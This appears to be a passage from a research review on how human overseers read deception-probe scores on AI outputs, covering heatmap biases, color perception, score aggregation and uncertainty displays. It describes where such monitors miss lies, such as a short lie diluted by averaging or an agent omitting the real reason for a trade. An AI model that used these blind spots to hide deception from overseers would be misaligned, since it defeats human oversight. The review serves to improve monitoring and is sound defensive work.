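In a follow-up, *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) used 150 Wikipedia sentences. They analyzed ratings from 64 people who saw random colors and 36 who saw colors based on SHAP values, another measure of influence. The table shows which factors had significant effects in the ordinary heatmaps.

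| Factor | English reviews, random | German, random | English reviews, real | Wikipedia, random | Wikipedia, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Order in the session | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Sentence length | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Rank of the color in the sentence | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Sentiment | yes | not tested | no | not tested | not tested |
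| Grammatical role | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Capitalization | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Word's position in the sentence | no | yes | no | no | no |
| How common the word is | no | no | yes | no | no |

Only word length mattered in every experiment. The sentiment effect has the weakest support, since it narrowly missed significance in the only other experiment that tested it. However, the third experiment may have missed some real effects because each participant saw only 50 sentences with the ordinary heatmap.

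The papers show most of the effects only as curves, but the German results include numbers for capital letters. Writing a word entirely in capitals raised its score by 1.9 units. One step on the seven-point rating scale is about 1.7 units wide, so this is an increase of about one point, although the result was only just significant. Capitalizing the first letter raised the rating by about a quarter of a point.

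### Neighboring words

Jacovi and colleagues also tested whether the color of a neighboring word changes a word's rating. They separated neighbors that form a common phrase with the rated word, such as "New" before "York", from unrelated neighbors.

When colors were assigned at random, readers judged a word with a medium-strength color as if its color were closer to that of a left-hand neighbor in the same phrase. If "New" was dark red, "York" seemed more important than its own color showed. Unrelated neighbors on either side had the opposite effect, so a word seemed less important next to a darker, unrelated one.

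With SHAP values, the word to the right within the same phrase affected the rating instead, and whether it raised or lowered the rating depended on how strong the rated word's own color was. Several of the results were close to the significance threshold. We can be fairly confident that neighbors affect ratings, but a developer couldn't reliably predict whether they would raise or lower the rating of a given word.

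### Long, emotive and isolated words

If a deception probe gives "no" and "transfer" the same raw score of +2 and a heatmap colors them identically, the word-length effect would make "transfer" look more deceptive. This bias is a problem for a deception display because denials often depend on short words such as "no", "not" and "never".

An emotive word such as "disgusting" may also look more deceptive than "Tuesday" when both have the same score. The participants were judging sentiment, so emotive words seemed like good evidence to them. Overseers looking for deception may react similarly to words like "secretly" or "hide". Their own suspicions would then affect how they read the probe's score, although they need the probe most when the text looks innocent. Apollo Research's probe sometimes reacts to text about deception, so the overseer and the probe could both be wrong about the same word.

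A word is isolated when little around it has any color or when the response is very short. It has the highest rank in its sentence, so the rank effect would make its score seem higher. In a two-word reply, the sentence-length effect could add to this. The rank effect suggests that people partly rescale the colors within each response, even when the scale is fixed. A legend that always shows the full red might give them a steadier reference point, but neither study tested one.

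The order effect would make the same red look more serious late in a shift than at the start. In the German experiment, ratings leveled off after about half of the 150 sentences. Schuff and colleagues deliberately gave no practice round, so a few dozen practice responses might remove much of the effect.

These predictions assume that overseers behave like crowdworkers rating importance. Trained staff may do better, and people judging how deceptive a word is may not have the same biases as people judging how important it is.

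### Small patches of color

Even a reader with none of these biases would have trouble comparing the colors of two words, because colors are harder to tell apart in small areas than in large ones. In *Modeling Color Difference for Visualization Design*, Szafir (2017) measured this effect for the dots, bars and lines in charts. Online participants saw two colored marks among gray ones and said whether the two colors matched. She calculated the color difference (ΔE) that participants noticed half the time.

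For a dot 6 pixels wide, the two colors had to differ by 8.4 in lightness, 16.1 from green to red or 19.5 from blue to yellow. For a dot 50 pixels wide, differences of 5.5, 6.8 and 8.0 were enough. Longer bars were easier to compare than shorter ones of the same thickness, but the benefit leveled off once a bar was about twice as long as it was thick.

Szafir didn't test highlighted words, but a highlight has roughly the shape of a bar, so her equations give an estimate. For differences in lightness, the equation is:

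smallest visible ΔE = 0.5 / (0.1061 − 0.0107/*t* − 0.003/*r*)

Here *t* is the bar's thickness in degrees of visual angle and *r* is its length divided by its thickness. The table uses this equation and her similar equations for the two color axes.

| Mark | Lightness | Green to red | Blue to yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlight behind a short word, 18 × 36 pixels | 5.5 | 6.9 | 8.5 |
| Thick underline, 6 × 36 pixels | 8.0 | 11.2 | 17.0 |

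On our earlier gray scale, which has a ΔE of 7.5 for each unit of raw score, the smallest visible difference in score between highlighted words is therefore about 0.7, not 0.3. Words at +0.7 and +1.3 would often look the same, although only the second is above the threshold.

The table also suggests that, when designing a color scale for highlighted words, a difference from green to red should count about 0.8 times as much as the same difference in lightness, and one from blue to yellow about 0.65 times as much.

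Surrounding colors also cause errors. A medium pink looks darker against white than beside a deep red. Szafir made all the other marks gray to limit this effect, so a heatmap with many different colors could be harder to read than her displays. But her marks were 125 pixels apart, and two adjacent words may be easier to compare. The shift in appearance could also explain why the ratings of unrelated neighboring words moved apart in the Wikipedia experiment. Jacovi and colleagues instead suggest that people judge a familiar phrase as a whole but compare unrelated words with each other, and their data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

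### Can people still read the text?

An overseer has to read the words as well as the colors, and a dark background makes black text hard to read. Web designers usually measure legibility by the contrast ratio:

contrast ratio = (*Y*₁ + 0.05) / (*Y*₂ + 0.05)

*Y*₁ and *Y*₂ are the luminances of the lighter and darker colors, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the main international standard, require a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 for ordinary text.

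Our gray scale runs from a lightness of 95 at a score of −4 to 35 at +4. With black text, this makes the highest-scoring words, which most need checking, the hardest to read. The text's contrast ratio falls from 18.5 at −4 to 2.7 at +4, and drops below 4.5 at about +2.1.

Ending the scale at a lightness of 50 keeps black text legible throughout, but it fits the same scores into a smaller range of lightness, so the smallest visible difference in score rises from about 0.7 to 1.0. Switching to white text on dark backgrounds would keep the full range, but the sudden change of text color would make +2.1 look like an important threshold when it isn't one.

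For most displays, the lighter scale with black text is the better compromise, because the overseer can get the exact score in other ways. *ColorA11Y* (2026), which describes a tool that recommends accessible colors to designers, offers some support for black text. On smooth color gradients, black text was among the fixes with significantly higher readability ratings. It did badly on photographs and textures, but a word's highlight is a single flat color.

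Some displays color or fade the letters themselves. This leaves the background white, but it can make low-scoring words pale and hard to read, and an overseer needs those words to understand the high-scoring ones.

### Bars instead of colors

If the score is shown as a bar separate from the text, the length of the word doesn't affect the size of the mark. In the third experiment by Schuff and colleagues, each participant also saw 50 sentences with a vertical bar for every word. The bars were all the same width, and each sat in a space with a fixed top and bottom, so people could see how close a score was to the maximum.

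The word-length effect disappeared, but the rank effect remained. The researchers were surprised that rank still mattered, because they had expected fixed endpoints to stop people from comparing words with their neighbors. How common a word was also still affected ratings. Overall, ratings were about 0.4 points out of seven lower than with colors, but the experiment had no correct answers, so we can't say which ratings were more accurate.

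Readers may prefer background color to bars under the words. Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025), in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, asked five medical experts to classify 200 research articles each. The display marked the words that a model had given most weight, using background color, darker letters or a horizontal bar under each word. For systematic reviews, the experts rated the highlighted words 2.58 out of 5 for helpfulness with background color and 1.75 with bars. On a standard workload questionnaire, their average frustration score was 30 with background color, 49 with bars and 28 when nothing was marked.

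With only five experts, these averages are uncertain, and the ratings don't show which display people read more accurately.

Limiting a horizontal bar to the width of its word brings back the word-length bias, because a full bar under "no" is shorter than a half-length bar under "transferred". Vertical bars avoid this but need more space between lines, so less of the transcript fits on the screen. They suit a researcher studying one response better than someone scanning hundreds.

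### Correcting the colors

A developer could instead keep the heatmap and adjust the colors to cancel the biases. Schuff and colleagues tried this using the model they had fitted to the first experiment's ratings. Their program works through a sentence one word at a time:

1. Predict how important the word will seem, given its color, length, sentence and other features.
2. Predict how important the same color would seem on a reference word.
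3. If the first prediction is higher, make the color slightly paler. If it is lower, make it slightly stronger.
4. Move to the next word, and go through the whole sentence repeatedly, since changing one color changes the rank of the others.

In the paper's examples, correcting the colors removed between 76% and 100% of the *predicted* bias. The results with real readers were much less convincing. Ratings no longer drifted over the session, but the drift wasn't significant with the ordinary heatmap in that experiment either. Word length still distorted the ratings, but in a different way, and sentence length and sentiment had significant effects only with the corrected colors. The correction also raised ratings by about 0.7 points overall.

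A more basic problem for a probe display is that correction makes the legend inaccurate, because two words with the same score can have different colors. A word just below the threshold could look as if it were above it because it has only two letters. An overseer who checked the number would reasonably conclude that the display was broken.

### Underlines and larger type

An underline leaves the background white, so it doesn't affect the text's contrast. *Tailored Real-time AR Captioning Interface for Enhancing Learning Experience* (2025) compared ways of highlighting words in live captions for deaf and hard-of-hearing students. Participants found underlines and background colors about equally easy to follow, but found underlines significantly less distracting.

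Colored underlines show graded scores poorly because they are so thin. Even the 6-pixel underline in the earlier table needs a much larger color difference than a highlight, and most underlines are thinner. Underlines work better as a simple mark for words above the threshold.

Increasing the font size was the most effective of nine techniques for making words stand out that Strobelt, Oelke and colleagues tested in *Guidelines for Effective Usage of Text Highlighting Techniques* (2016). But *Perceptual Biases in Font Size as a Data Encoding* (Alexander, Chang and colleagues, 2016) found that a word's length can affect how large its type seems, though less than designers often assume. Strobelt and colleagues also found that some pairs of techniques interfere with each other, so a developer who adds underlines to a heatmap should check that people can still read both.

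It helps to use any kind of mark sparingly. *DxHF* (2025), a paper on an interface for comparing AI answers, cites a study by Joshi and Vogel in which limiting the number of highlighted words improved reading performance. This is another reason to leave low scores uncolored, as long as the legend explains what a missing color means. One participant in the review experiment assumed that the model "probably didn't even notice" a word with no visible color, and an overseer could similarly assume that the probe had not scored an uncolored word.

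### A line in the margin and a number on hover

A plot in the margin beside a passage can show the passage's score as a position. *Data Verbalisation* (2025), a paper on the use of text in charts, notes that people read values more accurately from position and length than from area or angle. Szafir cites earlier work showing that color is less precise than position or size. A margin plot also has room for a fixed scale and a threshold line, like the one in Hollinsworth and colleagues' plots of agents' scores, and its size doesn't vary with word length.

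The plot's drawback is that it doesn't show which word scored +3 in a line that may contain 15. Adding a pale heatmap could show this. The combination seems sensible, but nobody seems to have tested it.

Showing the raw score on hover doesn't help much with comparisons, because reading several numbers is slower than comparing several bars, as *Data Verbalisation* points out. The overseer also has to decide which words to check, and may not hover over a "no" that looks harmless because it is short.

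In the medical-answer heatmap that Villavicencio and colleagues tested, readers could hover over a word to see its exact value and use a slider to highlight only words above a chosen level of uncertainty. The researchers didn't test the two features separately, so we don't know whether either one helped.

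## Should scores be shown per word, per passage or per response?

An overseer sorting hundreds of responses needs one score for each, and one who has opened a flagged response needs to see which passage raised its score. Scores for single words are noisy and mainly useful to researchers. The evidence that they are noisy comes from real probes, though most of these detect misuse or false statements rather than deception. The evidence on how people read scores comes from displays of a language model's uncertainty rather than of how suspicious a response is.

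### Noisy words and misleading averages

The blog post *Try training token-level probes* reports that deception scores sometimes swing up and down, so a reader can find signs of honesty and deception everywhere. At other times they are high almost throughout, and the reader can't tell where the lie is. The swings seem to be larger on text unlike the training data, and most live traffic is probably unlike it.

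Much of the variation in scores between words probably comes from the probe, although the model might really be "thinking about deception" at every peak. According to the post, Apollo Research's probes gave different patterns depending on which deception data they were trained on, whereas two good probes of the same thoughts should peak in roughly the same places. An overseer who tries to explain every red word will therefore often be explaining a quirk of the probe's training.

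Apollo Research scored each response by the mean of its token scores, which smooths out noise. But the team found that the mean gave the wrong verdict on some responses whose token scores looked reasonable. An overseer also can't tell from a single score for the whole response that the probe reacted to an honest confession of an earlier lie, but can see this if the passage is highlighted.

### When the mean and the maximum disagree

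Besides the mean and the maximum, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists the maximum of rolling means, which is the highest average over any *T* consecutive tokens.

This example uses 100-token responses in which innocent tokens, as before, have a mean score of −2 and a standard deviation of 1. It also assumes that the scores are independent. Flagging about 1% of innocent responses would require a threshold of −1.77 for the mean, +1.72 for the maximum and about −0.14 for the highest average of four neighboring tokens.

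| Response | Mean | Maximum | Highest four-token average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four neighboring tokens at +2, the rest at −2 | −1.84, passes | +2.0, flagged | +2.0, flagged |
| One token at +2, the rest at −2 | −1.96, passes | +2.0, flagged | −1.0, passes |
| Every token at −1 | −1.0, flagged | −1.0, passes | −1.0, passes |

The response with four high tokens could be an otherwise honest paragraph with one short lie. The maximum flags it, but the mean does not, because the 96 ordinary tokens outweigh the lie. The response with one high token could be a novelist's harmless question about an invented virus, which the maximum flags wrongly. The response with every token at −1 could be evasive throughout without any single striking word, and only the mean flags it.

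Longer responses are also more likely to trigger false alarms. With these assumptions, about 13% of innocent 100-token responses contain at least one token above +1.0, the single-token threshold from earlier examples, compared with 74% of innocent 1,000-token responses. A heatmap of a long, honest response will therefore usually contain at least one word in a warning color.

### How real probes behave

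At a strict threshold, the sycophancy probes that Bajwa and Poesio tested performed very differently depending on whether they used only the last token or averaged over the whole reply. When 1% of candid replies to unfamiliar arithmetic questions were flagged, a difference-of-averages probe caught 20% of sycophantic replies with the last token and 1.8% with the average. For deception, averaging helped their logistic-regression probe, raising its AUROC on unfamiliar data from 0.57 with the last token to 0.72.

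A probe trained only on last tokens is also a poor basis for a heatmap, because it never learned to score earlier words. When *Try training token-level probes* used such a probe to color whole sentences, the scores were diluted across the text.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, on three models. Taking the maximum across tokens was less accurate than using the last token in all six cases, by up to 0.10 AUROC on truthfulness. Averaging across tokens also reduced accuracy for truthfulness, but not for sentiment, which a review usually expresses throughout.

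The choice matters far more for long inputs. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on very long ones. Some contained an attack request before, after or among large amounts of code, while the innocent ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

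| How the probe combines tokens | Long attacks missed | Innocent long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Highest moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Highest single tokens | 0% | 43.97% |
| Highest weighted average of ten neighboring tokens | 3.03% | 1.23% |

The mean and the moving average use the same kind of linear probe, so differences in their results should come mostly from how they average the scores. The other two probes are more complex, which may account for some of their advantage or disadvantage. The mean was useless for finding a short request in a huge prompt, and scoring single tokens caused false alarms on almost half the innocent prompts. Scoring short passages avoided both problems.

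He and colleagues had similar results with probes for harmful intent. They average the scores in every window of 16 tokens and, during training, take the mean of the eight highest averages. Neighboring windows overlap, so one extreme token can raise all eight averages, but each by only a sixteenth of the token's score. They also penalize uneven scores in harmless conversations. At a 1% false-positive rate, their probe caught about 36% more harmful conversations than earlier probes of this type. The gains were much smaller on conversations of about 300 tokens than on the chemical and biological ones, which averaged about 3,000.

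Applying the same penalty to harmful conversations made detection worse, because the evidence can appear in several separate places. A display should therefore be able to highlight more than one passage.

These experiments measured detection, not how accurately overseers read the scores. But if the score is the highest ten-token average, the display can highlight those ten tokens to show the overseer which text caused the flag. A mean can't be traced to one passage this way because every token counts equally, so a long stretch of slightly raised scores can raise it more than the one dark red word that catches the eye.

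### Can a probe learn to mark the lie itself?

Most probes learn from labels for whole responses, which don't mark the words that contain the lie. *Try training token-level probes* tested training on labels for individual tokens instead. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote about 500 questions with a true and a false answer to each, such as a false answer that gives London as the capital of France. Claude 3.5 Haiku then marked the exact tokens that made about 100 of the answers false. The author used these labels to train a logistic-regression probe on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model.

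On new examples of the same kind, the probe mostly scored the false word high and everything else low. It failed on examples about Warsaw and Sofia, had trouble with names made of several tokens, and sometimes scored harmless numbers high. It also classified whole statements better than a probe trained on averages, though it was trained on far fewer. The two probes had different test sets, so luck may explain some of that difference.

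The probe didn't transfer well to statements in another format. Because Claude wrote the answers, the probe could learn to detect only whether a word was false, not whether Qwen intended to deceive anyone.

A larger study, *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), found that labels for short spans of text work well for invented names, dates and citations. It used Claude with web search to label these details in long answers. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 84%. On Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a method that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. Training small additions to the model along with the probe raised the AUROC to 0.90.

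Obeso and colleagues noticed that an error may occupy only part of a labeled phrase, such as the final digits in "born in 2002". Their training therefore rewards the probe if at least one token in a false phrase scores high, and they score each phrase by its highest token. Their example display highlights individual tokens in yellow and leaves those scoring below 0.4 uncolored. Giving the whole phrase the color of its highest-scoring token would probably be clearer for an overseer, since highlighting only half of a year looks like a mistake.

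Deception is harder to label word by word. An agent might explain a trade with three true reasons and leave out the inside tip that prompted it. No word in the explanation is false, so a word-level label has nothing to mark. Such a response needs a score for the passage or the whole explanation.

### What readers do with more detail

The most relevant evidence on readers comes from the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues. The 192 participants, in four groups of 48, each answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions with the help of prepared answers from GPT-4o-mini. Half of the prepared answers were wrong. Participants could follow links in the answer or search the web before deciding.

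| Display | Agreed with the model | Answered correctly | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| One bar per response | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Diagram of steps | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Word heatmap | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

Only the heatmap significantly raised how often people agreed with the answers. Every group agreed more often with right answers than with wrong ones, but the heatmap didn't significantly widen that gap. It seems to have made people more likely to agree in general, rather than better at telling right answers from wrong ones. None of the differences in accuracy was significant.

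The bar and the diagram made people less confident in their own answers. The diagram also reduced outside checking. People who saw it clicked links on 31.8% of questions and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 55.7% and 34.2% for people who were shown no uncertainty. The researchers suggest that people treated the diagram itself as a form of checking.

Marking doubtful words made people more likely to agree, and Villavicencio and colleagues think this is because the heatmap reassured them about the details. Most words in such a display may be pale, and a reader could take the pale words as confirmed. Some participants called the colors an "attention guide", while others called them "visual noise".

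*HoT* (2025) found a similar effect with highlights that link an AI's answer to supporting facts in the question. The highlights helped people check answers about 15 seconds faster but also tended to make them believe the answers were right. People noticed wrong answers only about 55% of the time. The reassuring effect is less surprising here because the highlights marked support rather than doubt.

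The medical experiment calculated uncertainty differently for each display. The heatmap used the probability the model gave to each word, which can be low just because several synonyms would fit. The bar used a confidence number the model generated when prompted, and the diagram used adjusted ratings of each step. The researchers chose the usual method for each level of detail to keep the displays realistic, so differences in the results may not be due to the level of detail.

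A red word in that study also meant that the model might be unsure, not that it might be lying. Overseers may react more strongly to suspected deceit, and one red word could make them distrust everything around it. But if the reassurance carries over, an overseer who sees one red word among 200 pale ones may let the response pass too readily. Nobody seems to have tested which happens.

### What readers want to know about a doubtful passage

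Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *U-Lens*, asked 12 people to read long AI-written texts, highlight anything that seemed uncertain and say what would help them judge it. The readers highlighted single dates, whole sentences, longer sections and relationships between sentences. One reader noticed that a text described something as already observed in 1054 but first detected in 1968. Neither year looks wrong alone, so a word heatmap could easily miss this kind of contradiction.

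Readers wanted to know why a passage was doubtful, what evidence would settle the question, and sometimes what an unfamiliar term meant. They asked to see the most doubtful parts first, with explanations they could open when needed and thresholds they could set themselves.

Mei and colleagues then built U-Lens, which highlights doubtful targets in the text, ranks them in a side panel, and opens a card for each with an explanation and a suggested check. They compared it with a simpler display that labeled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. Eighteen people used both displays and could make up to five checks on each text.

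With U-Lens, people wasted an average of 0.13 of their five checks on text without errors, compared with 1.75 with the sentence labels. They also finished faster, in 22.3 minutes instead of 28.8, and reported less mental effort. They judged 72.5% of the checked items correctly, compared with 62.5% with the sentence labels, but with so few people that difference wasn't statistically significant.

Both displays scored words and sentences the same way, so much of the improvement probably came from ranking and explaining the targets. But U-Lens changed several features together, so we can't tell which ones mattered. The researchers also avoided texts that were almost free of errors. If deception is rare, most responses an overseer opens will contain none, but a ranked list will still put something at the top. A probe display should leave the list empty when no passage passes the threshold.

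Explanations are harder to copy. A linear probe gives a score for "I never opened it" but no reason, and a language model asked for a reason could produce a plausible but false one. It would be safer to show a few training examples with similar scores, labeled as deceptive or honest.

Focused reading also had drawbacks. Six of the 18 participants worried that it broke up their reading or weakened their grasp of the whole text, and one said they would never check for an error in a sentence that U-Lens hadn't marked. Skipping unmarked sentences is a serious problem with a deception probe, which can miss most lies of an unfamiliar kind.

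### Summary first, detail on demand

In *Progressive Disclosure* (2018), people expected a system that showed scores word by word to be slightly more accurate than one that showed a single score for the whole document. After they had used both, there was no overall difference in how much they trusted each version or how often they chose it. One participant called the whole-document version "a lot less distracting".

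Participants in *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024) most often preferred highlights on whole phrases. The researchers wrote the factuality scores by hand, so the study shows what people prefer when the highlights are sensible, but not how they cope with a noisy detector.

For triage, these results favor a list with one score per response. If the responses are long, the score should come from the highest-scoring passage, because a mean can hide a short lie. A developer could also flag responses with a high mean, to catch those that are slightly suspicious throughout. Two rules that each flag 1% of innocent responses could together flag almost 2%, so the developer might have to raise both thresholds.

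Kramár and colleagues divide the work in a similar way between a probe and a language model. The probe classifies the clear cases alone, and the language model handles the prompts with middling scores, about 8% of the total. The combination made fewer errors than either did alone, though the margins of error were wide. An overseer could likewise save close reading for responses near the threshold, provided someone also checks a sample of the low-scoring ones.

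The detail should be easy to reach, because overseers may be as reluctant to open a second view as many participants in Reda's experiment were to switch color scales. When they open a flagged response, the display should go straight to the passage that raised the score and highlight it in one color, keeping the surrounding text readable. Researchers who want to know what triggered the probe can click again to see individual word scores.

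### Adjustable thresholds

Like the medical heatmap, U-Lens let readers set the minimum score for highlighting text. This control reduces clutter, and readers in the U-Lens interviews asked for it, but a small change in the minimum can greatly change how much text is highlighted. On the innocent traffic assumed earlier, a 1,000-token response would average the following number of highlighted tokens:

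| Highlight tokens above | Highlighted tokens per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| +1 | 1.4 |
| 0 | 23 |
| −1 | 159 |

Lowering the setting to −1 to be thorough would cover an honest response in marks, and raising it to +3 to reduce clutter could hide the phrase that caused the flag. Two overseers with different settings could also disagree about a response without realizing they had seen different displays.

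The control should therefore affect only the highlighting, and the threshold for flagging a response should stay the same for everyone. The passage that caused the flag should remain marked at every setting. Resetting the control to its default for each new response would also help, so that a setting chosen for one long transcript doesn't hide evidence in the next.

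## Can one color show both a score and its uncertainty?

One color can show both a score and its uncertainty, but people usually read the two values more accurately from separate marks. Some palettes try to solve this problem by fading uncertain scores, which is risky because overseers could miss a faded score that may reflect real deception. The evidence comes from maps, a table of air fares, and plates like those in color-blindness tests. Nobody seems to have tested any of these palettes on probe scores.

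### Why a probe score is uncertain

A score is uncertain when another reasonable probe, or slightly different text, would have produced a very different number. A borderline score can therefore be fairly certain, as when the threshold is +1.0 and every probe a developer trains scores the response at about +1.0.

The choice of training prompts can greatly change how well a probe detects deception. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model. The probes followed Apollo Research's design, which pairs an honest system prompt with a deceptive one, and varied in four ways. The wording of the two prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, the layer 2.7%, the set of training facts 2.5%, and the choice of tokens 0.6%. AUROC was measured on whole test sets, so these percentages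 don't show how much each choice would change the score of a single response.

Apollo Research's deceptive prompt begins "Pretend you are a deceptive person". A probe trained with this prompt had an AUROC of 0.374 on one test of lies told under pressure about facts the model knew, so lies tended to score lower than honest answers. Training with a prompt about dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC to 0.697. Probes trained on examples from the test sets reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets, so the activations usually did contain the information needed to detect the lies.

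Across the ten sets, prompts about specific kinds of deception improved AUROC by an average of 0.108. That figure is probably too high, because Natarajan and colleagues ran all these probes on each test set and reported the best one. With so many probes, one could beat the default by luck.

A developer can estimate this kind of uncertainty by training several probes with different prompts, putting their scores on a common scale and measuring the spread. Suppose five probes score each of two responses, with the threshold at +1.0 as before:

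| | Five probe scores | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | +2.2, +2.3, +2.4, +2.5, +2.6 | +2.4 | 0.16 |
| Response B | −0.3, +0.8, +3.6, +3.9, +4.0 | +2.4 | 2.0 |

A heatmap of the averages would give both responses the same color, although two of the five probes would let response B pass.

Agreement between probes is reassuring only if they are reasonably independent. Natarajan and colleagues found that the scores of six of their probes, including those for evasion, exaggeration and forgery, correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.97. Those six would usually agree even when they were wrong. They form one of five clusters, and a developer would learn more by using one probe from each cluster that targets deception.

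Noise across tokens also adds uncertainty. Averaging scores over a passage reduces this noise, but probably by less than if the tokens were independent, because neighboring tokens share most of their context.

Neither kind of spread reliably shows when a text is unlike the training data. Five probes trained on short statements of fact may all score a long coding session wrongly in the same way, and the display would then show a wrong score with low uncertainty. A developer would need a separate measure to detect such text, such as the distance between a response's activations and those in the training set.

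### Two values in one color

A bivariate colormap typically uses hue for the score and lightness or saturation for certainty. A word might go from blue to red as its score rises, and fade toward white as the score becomes less certain. The legend is a grid instead of a bar. For example, eight steps of score and four of certainty need 32 colors.

The two values can interfere with each other. Elmer, in *Symbol Considerations for Bivariate Thematic Maps*, describes four ways in which pairs of visual features combine:

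- **Separable** features, such as shape and lightness, are easy to attend to one at a time.
- **Integral** features merge. People see the height and width of a rectangle mainly as its overall size and shape.
- **Configural** pairs use the same feature twice and form a new pattern when the two values match, as when two gray half-circles make one unbroken circle.
- **Asymmetrical** features interfere more in some conditions than in others. Hue and lightness belong here, because differences in hue are hard to see in very dark marks.

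Hue also disappears as a color gets paler, since every color fades to the same white. If a display fades words with uncertain scores, the hue is weakest on the words the overseer has most reason to check.

The single-hue heatmaps that suit most probe scores have a worse problem, because they already use strength of color to show the score. If the display multiplies the score by the certainty, a score of 0.8 with 50% certainty gets the same tint as a fully certain score of 0.4. On a raw scale from −4 to +4, those scores are +2.4, which is well above the threshold, and −0.8, which is harmless. To avoid this, the developer has to show the score by hue and give up the steady change in lightness that makes order easy to see.

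The US Census Bureau published bivariate color maps in the 1970s. Wainer and Francolini tested such maps in 1980 and found that readers had trouble understanding them. Elmer later tested 55 people, mostly recruited from a university geography department, on maps showing invented data on pizza and chicken consumption in 36 counties. He used eight types of map, two for each way of combining features, and asked eight questions about each type. People answered 96.1% of the questions correctly, and accuracy didn't differ significantly between the types.

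Speed did differ. Questions took an average of 21.2 seconds with rectangles that varied in height and width, 23.0 with colored counties with symbols of different sizes on top, and 29.4 with color and transparency. The slowest type, a symbol made of spokes, took 38.3 seconds. People with training in mapmaking were no faster or more accurate than the others.

These maps had only three levels of each variable, and the participants answered one specific question at a time. An overseer can't spend 20 seconds on each colored word. Both variables were also quantities of food, so participants didn't have to decide how much to discount one because of the other.

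A newer experiment is closer to a probe display. Acosta-Hernández, Lex and He (2026), in *Evaluating Encodings for Bivariate Edges in Adjacency Matrices*, showed 156 people a grid of air fares between US states. Each cell was 23 pixels square, roughly the size of a highlighted short word, and showed the average fare on a route and its standard deviation. Separate groups saw one of four designs:

- a single color, with hue for the average and lightness for the spread
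- two small bars
- a colored cell with a square on top that grew with the spread
- a colored cell with a small bar on top that rotated as the spread grew

People were least accurate with the single color on most of the eight kinds of task. When they had to sort states by how much their fares varied, they scored about 60% with the single color and between 80 and 90% with the other designs. Even when they needed only the average, which the hue showed, their scores were 8 to 12% lower with the single color. The varying lightness seems to have made the hue harder to read. People did best with the two-bar design and the growing square, and they took about the same time with every design.

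Participants rated the rotating bar highly and the two-bar design as hard to read, but they were often more accurate with the two-bar design.

### How a value-suppressing palette works

A full grid uses as many colors for unreliable scores as for reliable ones. In *Value-Suppressing Uncertainty Palettes* (2018), Correll, Moritz and Heer instead give reliable scores a wide range of colors and uncertain ones a narrow range. The colors form a tree. Developers can set its number of layers and the number of branches from each color in the software, *Value-Suppressing Uncertainty Palettes (VSUPs)* (2018).

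The code for *Variance suppressing uncertainty palette*, a similar tool for the programming language R, uses four levels of uncertainty by default. They have 8, 4, 2 and 1 colors, which makes 15 in all instead of the grid's 32. The function works as follows:

1. Take a score and an uncertainty that both run from 0 to 1.
2. Use the uncertainty to choose a level, and so the number of colors available.
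3. Divide the scores into that many equal ranges and find the one that contains this score.
4. Take the color for the middle of that range, and lighten it more at the more uncertain levels.

The table follows a score of 0.8, which is a raw score of +2.4 on a scale from −4 to +4.

| Uncertainty | Colors available | Raw scores that share this color | Lightening |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.25 | 8 | +2 to +3 | none |
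| 0.25 to 0.5 | 4 | +2 to +4 | 37% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 2 | 0 to +4 | 65% |
| above 0.75 | 1 | −4 to +4 | 90% |

At the last level, every score gets the same very pale color from the middle of the palette, so an overseer can't tell whether the probes' average was −4 or +4. On a white page the word would also look almost uncolored, which on most probe displays means that the probe detected nothing. An uncertain score needs its own mark, such as a gray dotted outline, so that overseers don't read it as no detection.

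The threshold can disappear even sooner. At the most certain level, the threshold of +1.0 falls on the boundary between two colors. With four colors, it falls in the middle of a range from 0 to +2, so a harmless word at +0.2 and a flagged one at +1.9 look the same. Extending the scale to run from −4 to +6 would solve this by putting the threshold at the midpoint, which is a color boundary at every level except the last.

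The developer also has to choose what standard deviation counts as an uncertainty of 1, and this choice can change a response's color. If it is 2.5, response B has an uncertainty of 0.8 and turns neutral. If it is 5, response B has an uncertainty of 0.4 and keeps one of the four colors. Like the ends of the score scale, this value should stay fixed across responses.

### Do people use the uncertainty?

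In an online experiment by Correll and colleagues, people who made decisions from maps with a value-suppressing palette gave more weight to uncertainty than people who used ordinary bivariate maps. The researchers describe this as encouraging caution, but a cautious overseer could either let an uncertain response pass to avoid a false accusation or open it to avoid missing a deception.

In *Transparent Risks*, Matzen, Howell and colleagues (2024) expected a value-suppressing palette to make people more careful, but found no such effect. They asked 96 people to imagine living in a cabin near a wildfire and to decide whether to leave. Maps showed the probability that the fire would reach the cabin, in bands 10, 15 or 30 percentage points wide. Some maps used ordinary hues, and others used the value-suppressing palette, which made the colors duller when the bands were wider. People chose to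 leave about equally often with both. However, all the bands on a map had the same width, so nobody could compare vivid and dull regions on the same screen.

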